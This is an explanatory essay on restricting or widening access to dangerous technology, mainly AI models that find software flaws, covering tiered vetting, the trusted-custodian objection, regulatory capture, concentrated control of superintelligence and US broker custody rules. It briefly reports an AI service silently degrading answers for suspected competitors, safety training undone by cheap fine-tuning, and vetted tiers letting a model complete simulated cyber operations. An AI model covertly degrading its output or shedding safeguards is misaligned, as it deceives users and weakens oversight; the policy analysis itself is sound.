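# Gatekeeping or broad access for dangerous technology: the trusted-custodian problem

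## Restricting and sharing dangerous technology

A company that has built an AI model able to find serious flaws in software must decide who may use it. It can keep the model to itself, share it with a small group of firms whose software many people depend on, admit a much larger group of security workers after checking who they are, or offer it to everyone. In April 2026, two developers made different choices. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave roughly 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its own access program.

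The choice is hard because such a model is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. The skill that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Gatekeeping means limiting who may hold or use a technology to approved people or organisations. Broad access means letting anyone obtain and use it, and dealing with the resulting harm through law, defence and adaptation. Gatekeeping needs a custodian, a person or institution that holds something powerful or valuable on behalf of others, or decides who may use it. Custodians are common outside AI. Brokers hold their clients' money, certain companies issue the certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine sites, and governments decide which states may buy nuclear equipment and which laboratories may keep dangerous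 pathogens.

### Weights, services and structured access

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Elizabeth Seger, a policy researcher at the British think tank Demos, compared them in an interview with the Carnegie Council to an MP3 file, a string of numbers that is useless without a player to turn it into music. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them has the model. A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let users send requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

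In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) bases a theory of safe release on the difference between information and tools. A model's weights are information, which people can copy and inspect, but on the right computer they are also a tool. Under structured access, people use the model through a service the developer controls and never receive the model itself, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building.

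Structured access takes two sets of controls. Use controls set who may use the system, for what purpose and how much. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by altering the system or building their own version of it. Shevlane included both because he saw AI as dual-use on two levels: people can use a system directly for harm, and they can also retrain a system designed only for good ends to do harm.

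Shevlane thought a developer could not publish just enough of a model to allow only the good uses, because no level of practical know-how is enough for the beneficial applications but too little for the harmful ones. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried about offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not get any output without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the full model.

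### The range of options

When a model is fully closed, only the developer uses it. The developer can log every use, withdraw any employee's access, and change or delete the model when it finds a fault. It would lose that control mainly through theft of the weights. However, few people benefit from a closed model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked release methods from fully closed to fully open and pointed out that only the developer can study a fully closed system. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on AI models that find software flaws, added that secrecy can make the defensive gain narrow and dependent on whom the vendor privately decides to help.

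A developer can widen access to a model by approving a list of partners. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for Mythos Preview, use the model through Anthropic's API or cloud platforms, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, so a firm can scan its software without a copy of the weights. The developer can monitor each partner's use, cut a partner off, and repair the model for all of them at once. But it cannot fully see who is using a partner's access, and Solaiman noted that approved users may share a screen or a password. A partial remedy is to require that requests come from approved networks, which is the default for a model OpenAI trained to find and exploit flaws, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

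A list works much less well if the partners on it receive the weights. Solaiman judged gated downloads unreliable because researchers in the same circles pass files to one another. Weights may also leak early when a developer starts with a hosted service. In 2022, Stability AI first hosted its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

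Developers can give access to a far larger group by vetting people individually. A trusted-access programme gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. OpenAI relies on identity verification and "know-your-customer" checks, named after the duty of banks to establish who their clients are before serving them. The developer can remove one user without affecting the rest, but it still has to see what users do. OpenAI therefore warned that it may limit access under "zero data retention", where it keeps no record of requests, and on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

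A test that Anthropic ran on its model Claude Opus 5.5 shows how much depends on the vetting, as reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The model made five attempts at each of ten multistage cyber operations. With the safeguards that ordinary users face, the system blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, a tier for people who investigate incidents and analyse malicious software, it blocked 46 attempts at some point and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, for people with permission to simulate attacks, it blocked none and the model completed 34. These are the company's own figures on only ten tasks, but they suggest that an impostor who got through the vetting for the red-team tier would have a tool that completed about two-thirds of its attempts.

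A developer can also offer a model to the public without vetting users, and rely on safeguards that block dangerous requests. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to everyone in June 2026, shares its underlying model with the restricted Claude Mythos 5, which lacks key safeguards. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain high-risk subjects, the service passes the request to an older model, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described. The developer can still monitor, slow down or bar an account, and can tighten the safeguards quickly. But it knows little about its users, so it must judge mostly by the request, and an honest programmer's request can look like an attacker's. Anthropic said it was still working to reduce such false alarms. Users can also train an imitation on a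 model's answers, which developers try to prevent by capping the number of requests.

Developers lose nearly all of this control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They cannot monitor a downloaded copy, withdraw it or force a repair onto it. Shevlane surveyed ways of protecting a copy on the user's own machine, such as encrypted weights that work well only with a secret key, and called the effort "an uphill struggle". Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cited an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. A safety test on the published model is therefore weak evidence about the versions that others make from it.

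Users can run downloadable models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, inspect them without the developer's permission, and depend less on a few suppliers. But Seger told the Carnegie Council that most of the harms from these models require only the weights, while many of the benefits, such as learning how a model came to be as it is, also require the training code and records of development.

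### Matching access to the model

A society can choose different options for different AI systems. Toh and Jain proposed three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and its models have limited abilities and can be downloaded by anyone, even anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, and requires registration and identity checks that are stricter for more capable models. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use, and only for vetted purposes. Every use is recorded, and the weights are not public.

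A system goes into the highest tier that any of four measures indicates:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Here C stands for capability, A for autonomy, D for the consequences of failure in the field where people use the system, and S for its declared use and demonstrated safety. A model of moderate capability can therefore fall in Tier 3 because it runs for long periods with authority to act on its own. The proposal also caps the breadth of access, X, on a scale from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download). The rule is X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where the cap B may never rise as capability, autonomy or consequences grow, and may never fall as demonstrated safety improves.

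Toh and Jain's mathematics gives the direction of the rule but not its size. They attach no numbers to B, so a regulator would still have to decide how much danger justifies how much restriction, which is what people disagree about. Anthropic's practice also fits the rule poorly, because the company sells one underlying model to the public with blocks and to vetted customers without them. Toh and Jain concede that restriction concentrates capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish regardless. They claim only that restriction would make the spread of the most capable models rarer and more expensive.

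### What makes a gate hold

Restricting access works best for things that are hard to copy. Files are easy to copy, so one careless recipient can spread them worldwide. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to make, so a supplier that withholds the material keeps some control over a buyer who already knows the physics. Biology falls somewhere in between, because a laboratory can grow more of a pathogen from a sample, but checks can be placed on some of the equipment for making one from scratch. Shevlane gave the example of companies that print DNA to order and screen the orders. As DNA printers spread, some scientists want manufacturers to build locks into them.

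AI models are easy to copy but can be expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight specialised processors, costing $200,000 or more upfront, before servers. That price would stop a teenager but not a government or a rich criminal group, and renting computers is often easier than buying them. The barrier also falls over time because developers train small models to imitate large ones. Some small imitations of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer, according to the same paper.

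Developers predict the effects of a technology badly, so it matters whether they can undo a release. A developer that hosts a model can correct a mistake by withdrawing a feature, but one that has published the weights cannot recall them. Seger therefore suggested that a model can start closed while people study its effects, and open later. This argument favours caution at the start, but waiting also harms people if defenders go without a tool they need. Withdrawal is also never complete, because a user whose account is closed still knows about the flaws they have already found.

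The case for sharing a technology also depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders if they can repair the flaws before anyone exploits them, and helps attackers if repairs are slow. Open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and change) has a good record here because outsiders both find faults and supply fixes. Seger doubted that AI models would follow the same pattern, arguing that people will find their weaknesses easily but that the remedies depend on unsolved research problems.

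Restricting a capability can favor defenders by giving them access first. The benefit then depends on lead time, the period before the capability becomes available from another source. OpenAI made this case for its own restricted models in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A related idea is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing means. If attackers can download something equally good, restricting access prevents little harm and hinders the people it was meant to help. Some security researchers say limits on one of OpenAI's tiers leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relayed a report by TechCrunch. The strength of this complaint depends on how capable those open-weight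 models are. If the restricted model is much better, the same limits also deny attackers its advantage.

### Holder, chooser and overseer

People who argue about whether to trust a custodian often conflate three roles: holding the technology, choosing its users, and overseeing whoever chooses. One body may fill all three, or they may be split among several. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that in June 2026 OpenAI held a new model called GPT-5.6 Sol while the Trump administration approved the customers. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the least restricted tier of Anthropic's cyber programme.

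The holder has the most obvious opportunity for abuse because it needs nobody's permission to use what it holds. Finance has long dealt with this risk through segregation, which keeps clients' assets legally and physically separate from the custodian's own. An AI developer cannot separate itself from its model in the same way because it has to run the model to serve anyone.

Whoever chooses who can use a dangerous technology also decides who gets an advantage. OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred objective criteria and automated checks. Clear criteria reduce favouritism, but somebody still writes them, so a firm that fails the check is still subject to a central decision.

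The overseer needs enough information to tell whether the holder and the chooser act as they promised, and must correct them if they do not. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguished three levels of access for outside testers, from "black-box" access with minimal information about the model to "white-box" access with comprehensive information. Testers with white-box access might learn exactly what a model can do without learning which applicants the developer turned away, or why, so an overseer also needs records of those decisions to check the chooser. Toh and Jain recommended that independent bodies certify the tiers, since developers who grade themselves have no outside check and legislation is slow.

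Shevlane argued that giving everyone the technology, instead of relying on custodians, would let people use it but give them no say in how others use it. The gains may also go to those who are already powerful. An employee, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. This argument weakens the claim that release is inherently democratic, but it does not show that the developer deserves the control it keeps. Shevlane accepted that only a wider system of governance could share that power.

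Such a system has to keep working for as long as the custodian holds the technology. The trusted-custodian problem is that a custodian chosen because it is trustworthy now may not stay trustworthy for that long. Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, contributes to this problem. So does institutional drift, in which new leaders, owners, incentives or political pressure change an institution's aims or conduct.

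## Why trusted custodians may not stay trustworthy

The trusted-custodian objection to gatekeeping has four premises:

1. Restricting a dangerous technology gives the custodian a power that other people lack.
2. The custodian must hold that power for as long as the technology stays dangerous and hard to get elsewhere.
3. Over that time the custodian's leaders, owners, incentives or political masters are likely to change, and outsiders cannot count on stopping a change for the worse.
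4. A custodian that goes bad can do more harm than the people whom the restriction kept out.

If all four premises are true, gatekeeping is the more dangerous policy in the long run, however good the custodian was at the start. The first is nearly true by definition, since a gate that gave its keeper no advantage would restrict nothing. The other three are factual claims, and whether they are true depends on the technology. A government has to keep nuclear material for generations, but the developer of a model that finds software flaws may be the only one with that capability for just a few months, which leaves the developer little time to change.

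### A dispute about licences

In AI, the objection developed in a debate over licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed government standards for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. Its 24 authors included academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper gave three reasons for treating these models differently from other software: dangerous abilities can appear without the developer noticing, users find ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly. When Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could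 build one.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to set safety standards, gather information about what developers were doing, and enforce compliance. The strongest tool they proposed was a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps a second licence to develop one, because thieves can take a model before its release. They reserved licensing for the riskiest activities and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also did not assume that restriction must last, and compared it to the way security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the vendor has a fix.

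Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, reviewed a draft of the proposal with the cooperation of some of its authors and published his criticism the same month. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that because the models are general-purpose, nobody can guarantee that they are harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail email. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore limit the public to structured access. Staff inside the company can still retrain the model, study its workings and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone outside keeps growing.

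Howard then predicted how other people would respond. Anyone who wants money or power now needs full access. Some will steal the weights through bribery or blackmail, and rich organisations will train their own. Others will look for jobs at the companies that hold the models or in the government departments that control them. A licensing board with the final say over who may build the technology would be, in his words, "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

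He considered two futures. If AI stops improving, licensing is unnecessary but its harm is tolerable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the gap between people who have the model and people who don't becomes intolerable. His objection is therefore strongest in the case for which Anderljung and colleagues designed their licences.

Howard preferred to regulate what people do with AI. Someone who harms others would be liable, companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would protect dangerous equipment such as desktop DNA printers. He thought openly available models would let far more experts look for threats and work on defences, though he said open source was no "silver bullet".

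Howard claimed that nobody can contain models because they are so easy to copy, and also that containment would give a few companies overwhelming power. These claims conflict if they describe the same moment, but they can both be true in sequence. The companies have a monopoly until someone steals the weights, and then criminals have the model while law-abiding people still do not. How bad this is depends on how long each stage lasts and how many organisations can afford to build their own model. Howard put the cost of a leading model at about $100 million, which hundreds of companies could pay. Three years later, Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) put the full cost in the billions. The higher cost makes concentration more likely and leaves fewer outsiders able to catch up legally.

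Howard also argued that a model harms nobody until someone uses it, so developing one cannot be a harmful activity. But Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that companies use models before release, testing them on paid workers and using them internally, which blurs the line between development and use. A regulator of use would need to monitor what developers do internally, which is much of what a development licence was meant to allow.

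Howard's central charge, that the licensing paper ignored the imbalance of power, was partly wrong. Anderljung and colleagues listed centralisation, abuse of government power and capture among the dangers of their proposal. To counter centralisation, they proposed action against abuses of market dominance and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. Neither measure would give outsiders access to frontier models, so the gap Howard described would remain.

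### How a custodian changes

A custodian can become less trustworthy even if no one in it becomes worse. Leaders retire, die or lose their posts, and the people who choose their successors may value growth or loyalty more than caution. If a licence names the organisation, the successor inherits the founder's power, but the public's reasons for trusting the founder do not carry over, because they were based on what the founder had done.

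A sale can replace a custodian's whole leadership at once. The buyer of an AI developer gets its models, its servers and its power to approve users, and may have bought the company for them. A government can reserve the right to block such a sale, but this protects the public only while the government wants a trustworthy owner.

Commercial pressure changes a custodian more slowly, and can do so without a change of personnel. Howard predicted that organisations founded to develop AI for the good of society would end up chasing profit like other companies, under managers who are good at it. A custodian may still believe in its purpose while interpreting the rules in its own favour. Konwinski's example was an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski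 was less troubled by the policy than by Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its own. The reversal is evidence that outside criticism can still correct a custodian, but only once critics learn what it is doing.

Governments can make a custodian act against its will. They can threaten a company with prosecution, withhold contracts or order it to admit or exclude particular users. Anderljung and colleagues warned that narrow political interests, or corrupt and authoritarian regimes, could abuse the power to restrict AI. Officials can control a technology more easily when they have only a few firms to pressure. An election can also abruptly give the same legal powers to different people.

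Theft defeats the purpose of having a custodian even if the custodian remains trustworthy, because the thief gets the technology without accepting the duties that came with it. Restricting access also makes a stolen copy more valuable, since fewer people can get the technology lawfully. As a custodian gets better at keeping others out, it therefore has to spend more on security.

The role of custodian also attracts people who want power. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes*, the computer scientist and legal scholar Nick Szabo (2001) wrote that designers of secure communication systems found it hard to resist the ambition to become the next Visa, and that people who imagine themselves as the trusted intermediary come to favour designs that need one. The appeal of the role may therefore affect whether a custodian exists at all, as well as who runs it. It is uncertain how much this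 corrupts the selection of custodians. People often gain power because others find them cooperative and reliable, and an organisation can choose leaders it has watched for years. But people also have more reason to fake reliability when a role carries a lot of power.

### Guarding the guardian

Szabo recommended replacing the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". A company that trusts an outside body to check identities is vulnerable to that body, and the designer who included it has moved a security problem elsewhere. The body also gains a say in who may use the system. Szabo thought designers overlook these drawbacks because an assumption is easy to write down, while the institution that has to make it true needs staff, audits and legal protection.

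Szabo did not want to abolish intermediaries. He described companies such as Visa and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, as hubs that let strangers deal with one another, and thought that many poorer countries suffered from the lack of them. His earlier essay, *Designing Trusted Services with Group Controls* (Szabo, 2000), credited business communities with centuries of practice in deciding how far to trust a stranger. He advised designers to list every party on whom a system depends, estimate the costs and risks of each, and then reduce or divide the dependence.

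Szabo also advised leaving some small security weaknesses unfixed. The designers of SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, accepted a weakness in the first connection between two machines rather than rely on an outside body to vouch for them. Szabo knew of no case in which an attacker had used this weakness to breach a user's privacy. By the same reasoning, when a dangerous technology's marginal risk is low, the custodian may be a bigger hazard than the misuse it prevents.

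Szabo preferred to replace institutions with mathematics, which has limits as a way of guarding AI. A cryptographic scheme can keep a file locked until three people have entered their keys, but it cannot establish whether those three have good reasons for unlocking it, or whether whoever is asking for the file is the person named in the documents.

Governments usually rely on a regulator for such judgements. The classic reason to doubt that this works comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out new competitors may be worth a lot to a few firms and cost each member of the public very little, so the firms lobby hard for it and the public barely notices. Stigler's evidence included state limits on the weight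 of trucks and the licensing of occupations. Requiring a licence to develop AI would restrict entry in the same way.

Anderljung and colleagues offered a different explanation of capture, in which a regulator that knows less than the companies has to rely on their expertise and adopts their outlook along with it. They proposed recruiting experts, consulting a wide range of interest groups, rotating officials between roles, and making former regulators wait before they join the industry. Better expertise addresses the regulator's ignorance, but it does much less about the problem Stigler described, in which officials understand the industry well and benefit from pleasing it.

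Adding a body to watch the regulator raises the question of who watches that body. Leonid Hurwicz used this question as the title of his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He studied how rules can lead self-interested people to a desired result, and he saw that such rules achieve nothing unless somebody enforces them. The enforcer has interests too, and so does the enforcer's supervisor. Hurwicz considered whether the chain might end with people who enforce the rules out of ethical conviction. Two bodies can also watch each other, and voters can dismiss the people at the top, so the chain need not be endless. None of these arrangements guarantees good conduct, but the objection to custodians holds only if they fail often, and Hurwicz's puzzle alone does not show how often they do.

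Konwinski argued that "good intentions are not a governance system." He took the dangers of AI seriously, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and rejected openness at all costs. He proposed a research commons, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give independent scientists enough computing power and access to advanced models to work at the frontier. More people could then discover when a company's safety claims were wrong. But the commons would have to decide which scientists to admit, so it would also be a custodian, though one with less reason to protect a company's profits.

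### Why open access might be worse

The strongest case for gatekeeping accepts that custodians often fail. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if some technology made mass destruction easy. Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) quotes the main example from an earlier version of Bostrom's paper. In that example, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban research in nuclear physics or try to remove all glass, metal and electricity from circulation. If they failed, factions might fight with such bombs until nobody could build one from the ruins.

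Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". The encyclopedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis* lists the three features of that condition: states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has a limited ability to govern itself, and people have diverse motives. The diversity of motives matters most for open access. If one person in a million is enough to cause devastation, the world is not made safe by the fact that most people, as Howard rightly said, have no wish to hurt others.

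The Next Web (2019) listed four ways Bostrom considered to avoid the danger: restricting technological development, changing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. Bostrom thought the danger gave some reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, though other considerations could outweigh that reason. He argued that nobody should be confident the hypothesis was false, but he did not claim to know it was true.

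The hypothesis weakens the fourth premise of the objection, because a corrupt custodian may do less harm than a war of everyone against everyone. It does not show that any particular technology is as dangerous as Szilard's imaginary bomb. The Robin Hood version of the argument assumes that only the strong lose from open access, so it fails if everyone loses. But Bostrom's remedies also create powerful custodians, since a police force that can prevent every secret attack can also stop the opposition from meeting in secret. Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

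Open access can also go wrong when everyone involved means well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described how in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose five laboratories each hold a copy of the same file, which would do great harm if published, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for all of them, and adding laboratories makes a mistake more likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed that people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide instead of acting only on their own judgement.

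The unilateralist's curse is a reason to make decisions about irreversible releases jointly. It supports relying on a single custodian less strongly, because nobody can outvote the custodian when it is wrong. The curse also works in the opposite direction when any one member of a group can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and a useful technology may stay restricted because one agency out of five misjudged it.

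Seth Herd (2026) defended concentrated control more directly in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people, and Herd considered an ASI that obeys whoever controls it. He argued that competition for power makes rulers cruel. A monarch who may lose his throne and his life has reason to crush rivals, and his courtiers have reason to lie to him. A ruler with an obedient ASI would be safe, rich beyond need and able to get an honest answer to any question. Most people care somewhat about others, so Herd expected such a ruler to treat people well and to improve over time. He put the risk of very bad outcomes at 1–10%, but said his uncertainty was large.

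Herd thought broad access to the same technology would be less stable. Each holder could use it to invent new weapons or build an even stronger AI, and the first to attack might win. Defenders would need a defense against every new weapon. They could watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks, but the watchers would then have the concentrated power that broad access was meant to prevent. In an earlier post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, he had concluded that the world might survive a handful of governments with such systems, though not indefinitely.

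Herd debated these claims in writing with a writer who uses the name cousin_it, in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people*. Both cited Leopold II of Belgium. Herd argued that Leopold committed atrocities in the Congo out of greed for rubber, and that a ruler with an ASI would have no need to exploit people that way. cousin_it replied that Leopold treated Belgians well, and concluded that abuse depends on the difference in power. The case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the Congolese were both less powerful than the Belgians and more profitable to exploit.

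Other objections do not depend on history. A ruler might reject an adviser that contradicts him and ask for flattery, or might sincerely believe in an ideology and force it on everyone else. One reader suggested that comfort makes people complacent, and another that a ruler who is safe from violence would still crave admiration. Herd accepted that status could remain a problem. His opponent also disputed the claim about weapons, arguing that medicine and policing advance along with them. But the opponent expected "the big guy with the big AI" to stop the largest weapons, so even his version of broad access relies on a custodian with superior tools.

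*Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) describes a similar middle position, in which people could cope with some harmful AI systems if responsible actors controlled the vast majority of the computing power that runs AI and society did the work to favour defence over attack. This requirement is looser than Bostrom's because it does not depend on stopping every dangerous person, but it still depends on the responsible actors staying responsible.

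Herd's argument does little to support the case for today's custodians, because it concerns a ruler whose power is absolute and secure. An AI company has to worry about competitors, investors and a government, and Herd himself said that competition makes people worse. He also limited his case to AI that could threaten humanity's existence, thought that open-weight models in their current form probably made the world safer, and would have preferred to slow development down if possible.

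### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows what the two sides need to believe. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a custodian has a 2% chance each year of going bad, and the chance is the same every year. The probability that it has gone bad within T years is

1 − 0.98^T

This is about 1% after six months, 18% after ten years and 51% after 35 years. A six-month restriction therefore requires much less trust in the custodian than one that lasts a working lifetime.

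Suppose that each user has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a disaster with the technology. With a million users, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 9.5%. If the custodian admits only 50,000 vetted users who are each as risky as anyone else, the chance falls to 0.5%. If each user's chance is instead 1 in 100 million, open access carries only about a 1% chance of disaster a year. The table adds the custodian's own 2% to the risk from its vetted users.

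| Yearly risk per user | Open access, one million users | One custodian and 50,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Gatekeeping is safer than broad access in the first row and more dangerous in the second. The two policies are equally risky when each user's yearly chance is about 1 in 47 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small in advance, so people who agree about everything else can easily disagree about which policy is safer.

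In this model, both risks grow over time, but the safer policy stays safer. Over ten years, the first row becomes 63% for open access and 22% for gatekeeping, and the second becomes 9.5% and about 19%. Opponents of gatekeeping who rely on the passage of time therefore need a further assumption. For example, the custodian's yearly chance of going bad might rise as its founders leave, or a bad custodian might stay in place for decades while a single misuse is over quickly.

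Dividing control among several custodians can reduce the risk that comes from the custodian. Suppose that any release needs the consent of three out of five custodians, and that each has a 10% chance of being bad. If they go bad independently, the chance that at least three are bad is 0.86%, compared with a 41% chance that at least one is. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single pressure, such as an order from the government they all live under, makes all five go bad at once. The chance that at least three are bad then rises to about 5.8%, almost all of it from the shared pressure. Five companies in one country with the same investors may therefore give much less protection than five independent custodians would.

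Shared control also makes a system less reliable. In Szabo's example, messages pass through a chain of computers to hide the sender. The sender stays private as long as one computer in the chain is honest, but the message is lost if any of them breaks down. Under a three-of-five rule, custodians can still reach a decision when two are absent, but three bad or frightened ones could block a release that would save lives.

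The model's largest simplification is that it also treats every failure as equally severe. A user might cause one outbreak or one power cut, while a corrupt custodian might use the technology against a whole population for years. In the first row of the table, gatekeeping loses its advantage if a bad custodian does more than about four and a half times as much harm as a single misuse. The result in the second row could also reverse if a user's misuse could kill millions and a bad custodian would only overcharge its customers.

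The table also leaves out the good that people do with the technology. In this example, the restriction shuts out 950,000 people, some of whom would have used the technology to cure diseases or repair software. If the excluded people were as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one of the same size, keeping them out would not improve safety, and the risk from the custodian would remain.

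## Financial custodians

Millions of Americans keep their savings with firms whose managers they have never met. US law restricts what these firms can do with clients' assets, requires outside checks, and sets out in advance how to return the assets if a firm collapses, so clients don't have to judge whether the managers are honest. Some of these firms have failed publicly, and courts have calculated the losses, so the consequences of a custodian's misconduct are better documented in finance than in most fields.

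### How a broker must keep customers' assets

A broker-dealer trades shares, bonds and other securities both for customers and for itself, so it may be tempted to fund its own trading with customers' property. The main US safeguard is segregation of that property under Rule 15c3-3, the customer protection rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, introduced the rule in *Broker-Dealers; Maintenance of Certain Basic Reserves* (1972). The rule is meant to prevent a delay or shortfall in returning customers' property when a broker fails, according to Mondaq's *Are Your Customer Accounts in Order*.

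A broker must keep "possession or control" of all securities that a customer has fully paid for. When a customer has bought securities with borrowed money, the current rule in eCFR's *Customer protection* lets the broker use securities worth up to 140% of what the customer owes. If a customer owes $10,000 and holds shares worth $20,000, the broker can pledge $14,000 of the shares to finance the loan and must keep the other $6,000 under its control.

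The broker may leave the securities with a bank, but only if the bank confirms in writing that neither it nor its creditors have any claim on them. Every business day, the broker must compare the securities it controls with those it is required to control. If it finds it has pledged a customer's shares for its own borrowing, it must order their release by the next business day and recover them within two more business days.

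Cash works differently, because a broker does not keep each customer's dollars in a separate box. It calculates a reserve:

R = max(0, C − D)

C is roughly what the broker owes its customers, including cash it has raised by using their securities, and D is roughly what customers owe the broker. A broker that owes customers $900 million and has lent customers $700 million must put at least $200 million in a special bank account for the exclusive benefit of customers. The broker can therefore lend one customer's idle cash to another customer but cannot use it for its own trades.

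Most brokers make this calculation weekly, and those with average credits of $500 million or more make it daily. The bank must agree in writing never to treat the account as security for a loan to the broker. Cash at a bank affiliated with the broker does not count towards the reserve, nor does any part of a cash deposit at an unaffiliated bank above 15% of that bank's equity capital. A broker that misses a deposit must notify its regulators immediately.

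The weak point is that the broker's own staff do the calculation and move the money. The bank may presume that any withdrawal request complies with the rule, so it need not ask why the broker wants the cash. An outsider may learn of a violation only when the broker reports it or an examiner finds it.

### How an adviser is kept away from the money

An investment adviser decides what to buy for a client and does not need to hold the client's assets. Rule 206(4)-2, the custody rule, separates the two jobs. Under its broad definition of custody, an adviser with a power of attorney to withdraw a client's money has custody even if the money never enters the adviser's own account.

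Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an adviser with custody of clients' assets must normally place them with a "qualified custodian", such as a bank or a registered broker-dealer. The custodian keeps them in an account under the client's name, or in one that contains only clients' assets. The adviser must have good reason to believe that the custodian sends each client a statement at least every quarter. If the adviser also sends statements, they must urge the client to compare the two sets. Clients who do so may discover profits that the adviser has invented.

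The rule also requires an independent accountant to verify the assets once a year in a surprise examination. The accountant chooses the date, which must vary from year to year. An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day. An accountant who resigns or loses the job must file a statement within four business days explaining any problems with the examination that contributed to the departure. This makes it harder for an adviser to quietly replace an accountant who raises problems.

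An adviser whose only custody is the power to deduct its fee is exempt from the surprise examination, and many private funds can substitute an annual audit. A separate rule in the eCFR is stricter for investment funds that hold their own assets, requiring their accountant to examine those assets three times a year, at least twice without notice.

### Getting the assets back

Because customer property is segregated, customers of a failed broker share it in proportion to their claims, ahead of the broker's ordinary creditors. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), which Congress created in 1970 and brokers fund, can add up to $500,000 per customer, of which at most $250,000 can be for cash. It does not cover losses from a fall in the market. If the segregated property covers 90% of claims, a customer owed $2 million gets $1.8 million from that property and the last $200,000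 from SIPC.

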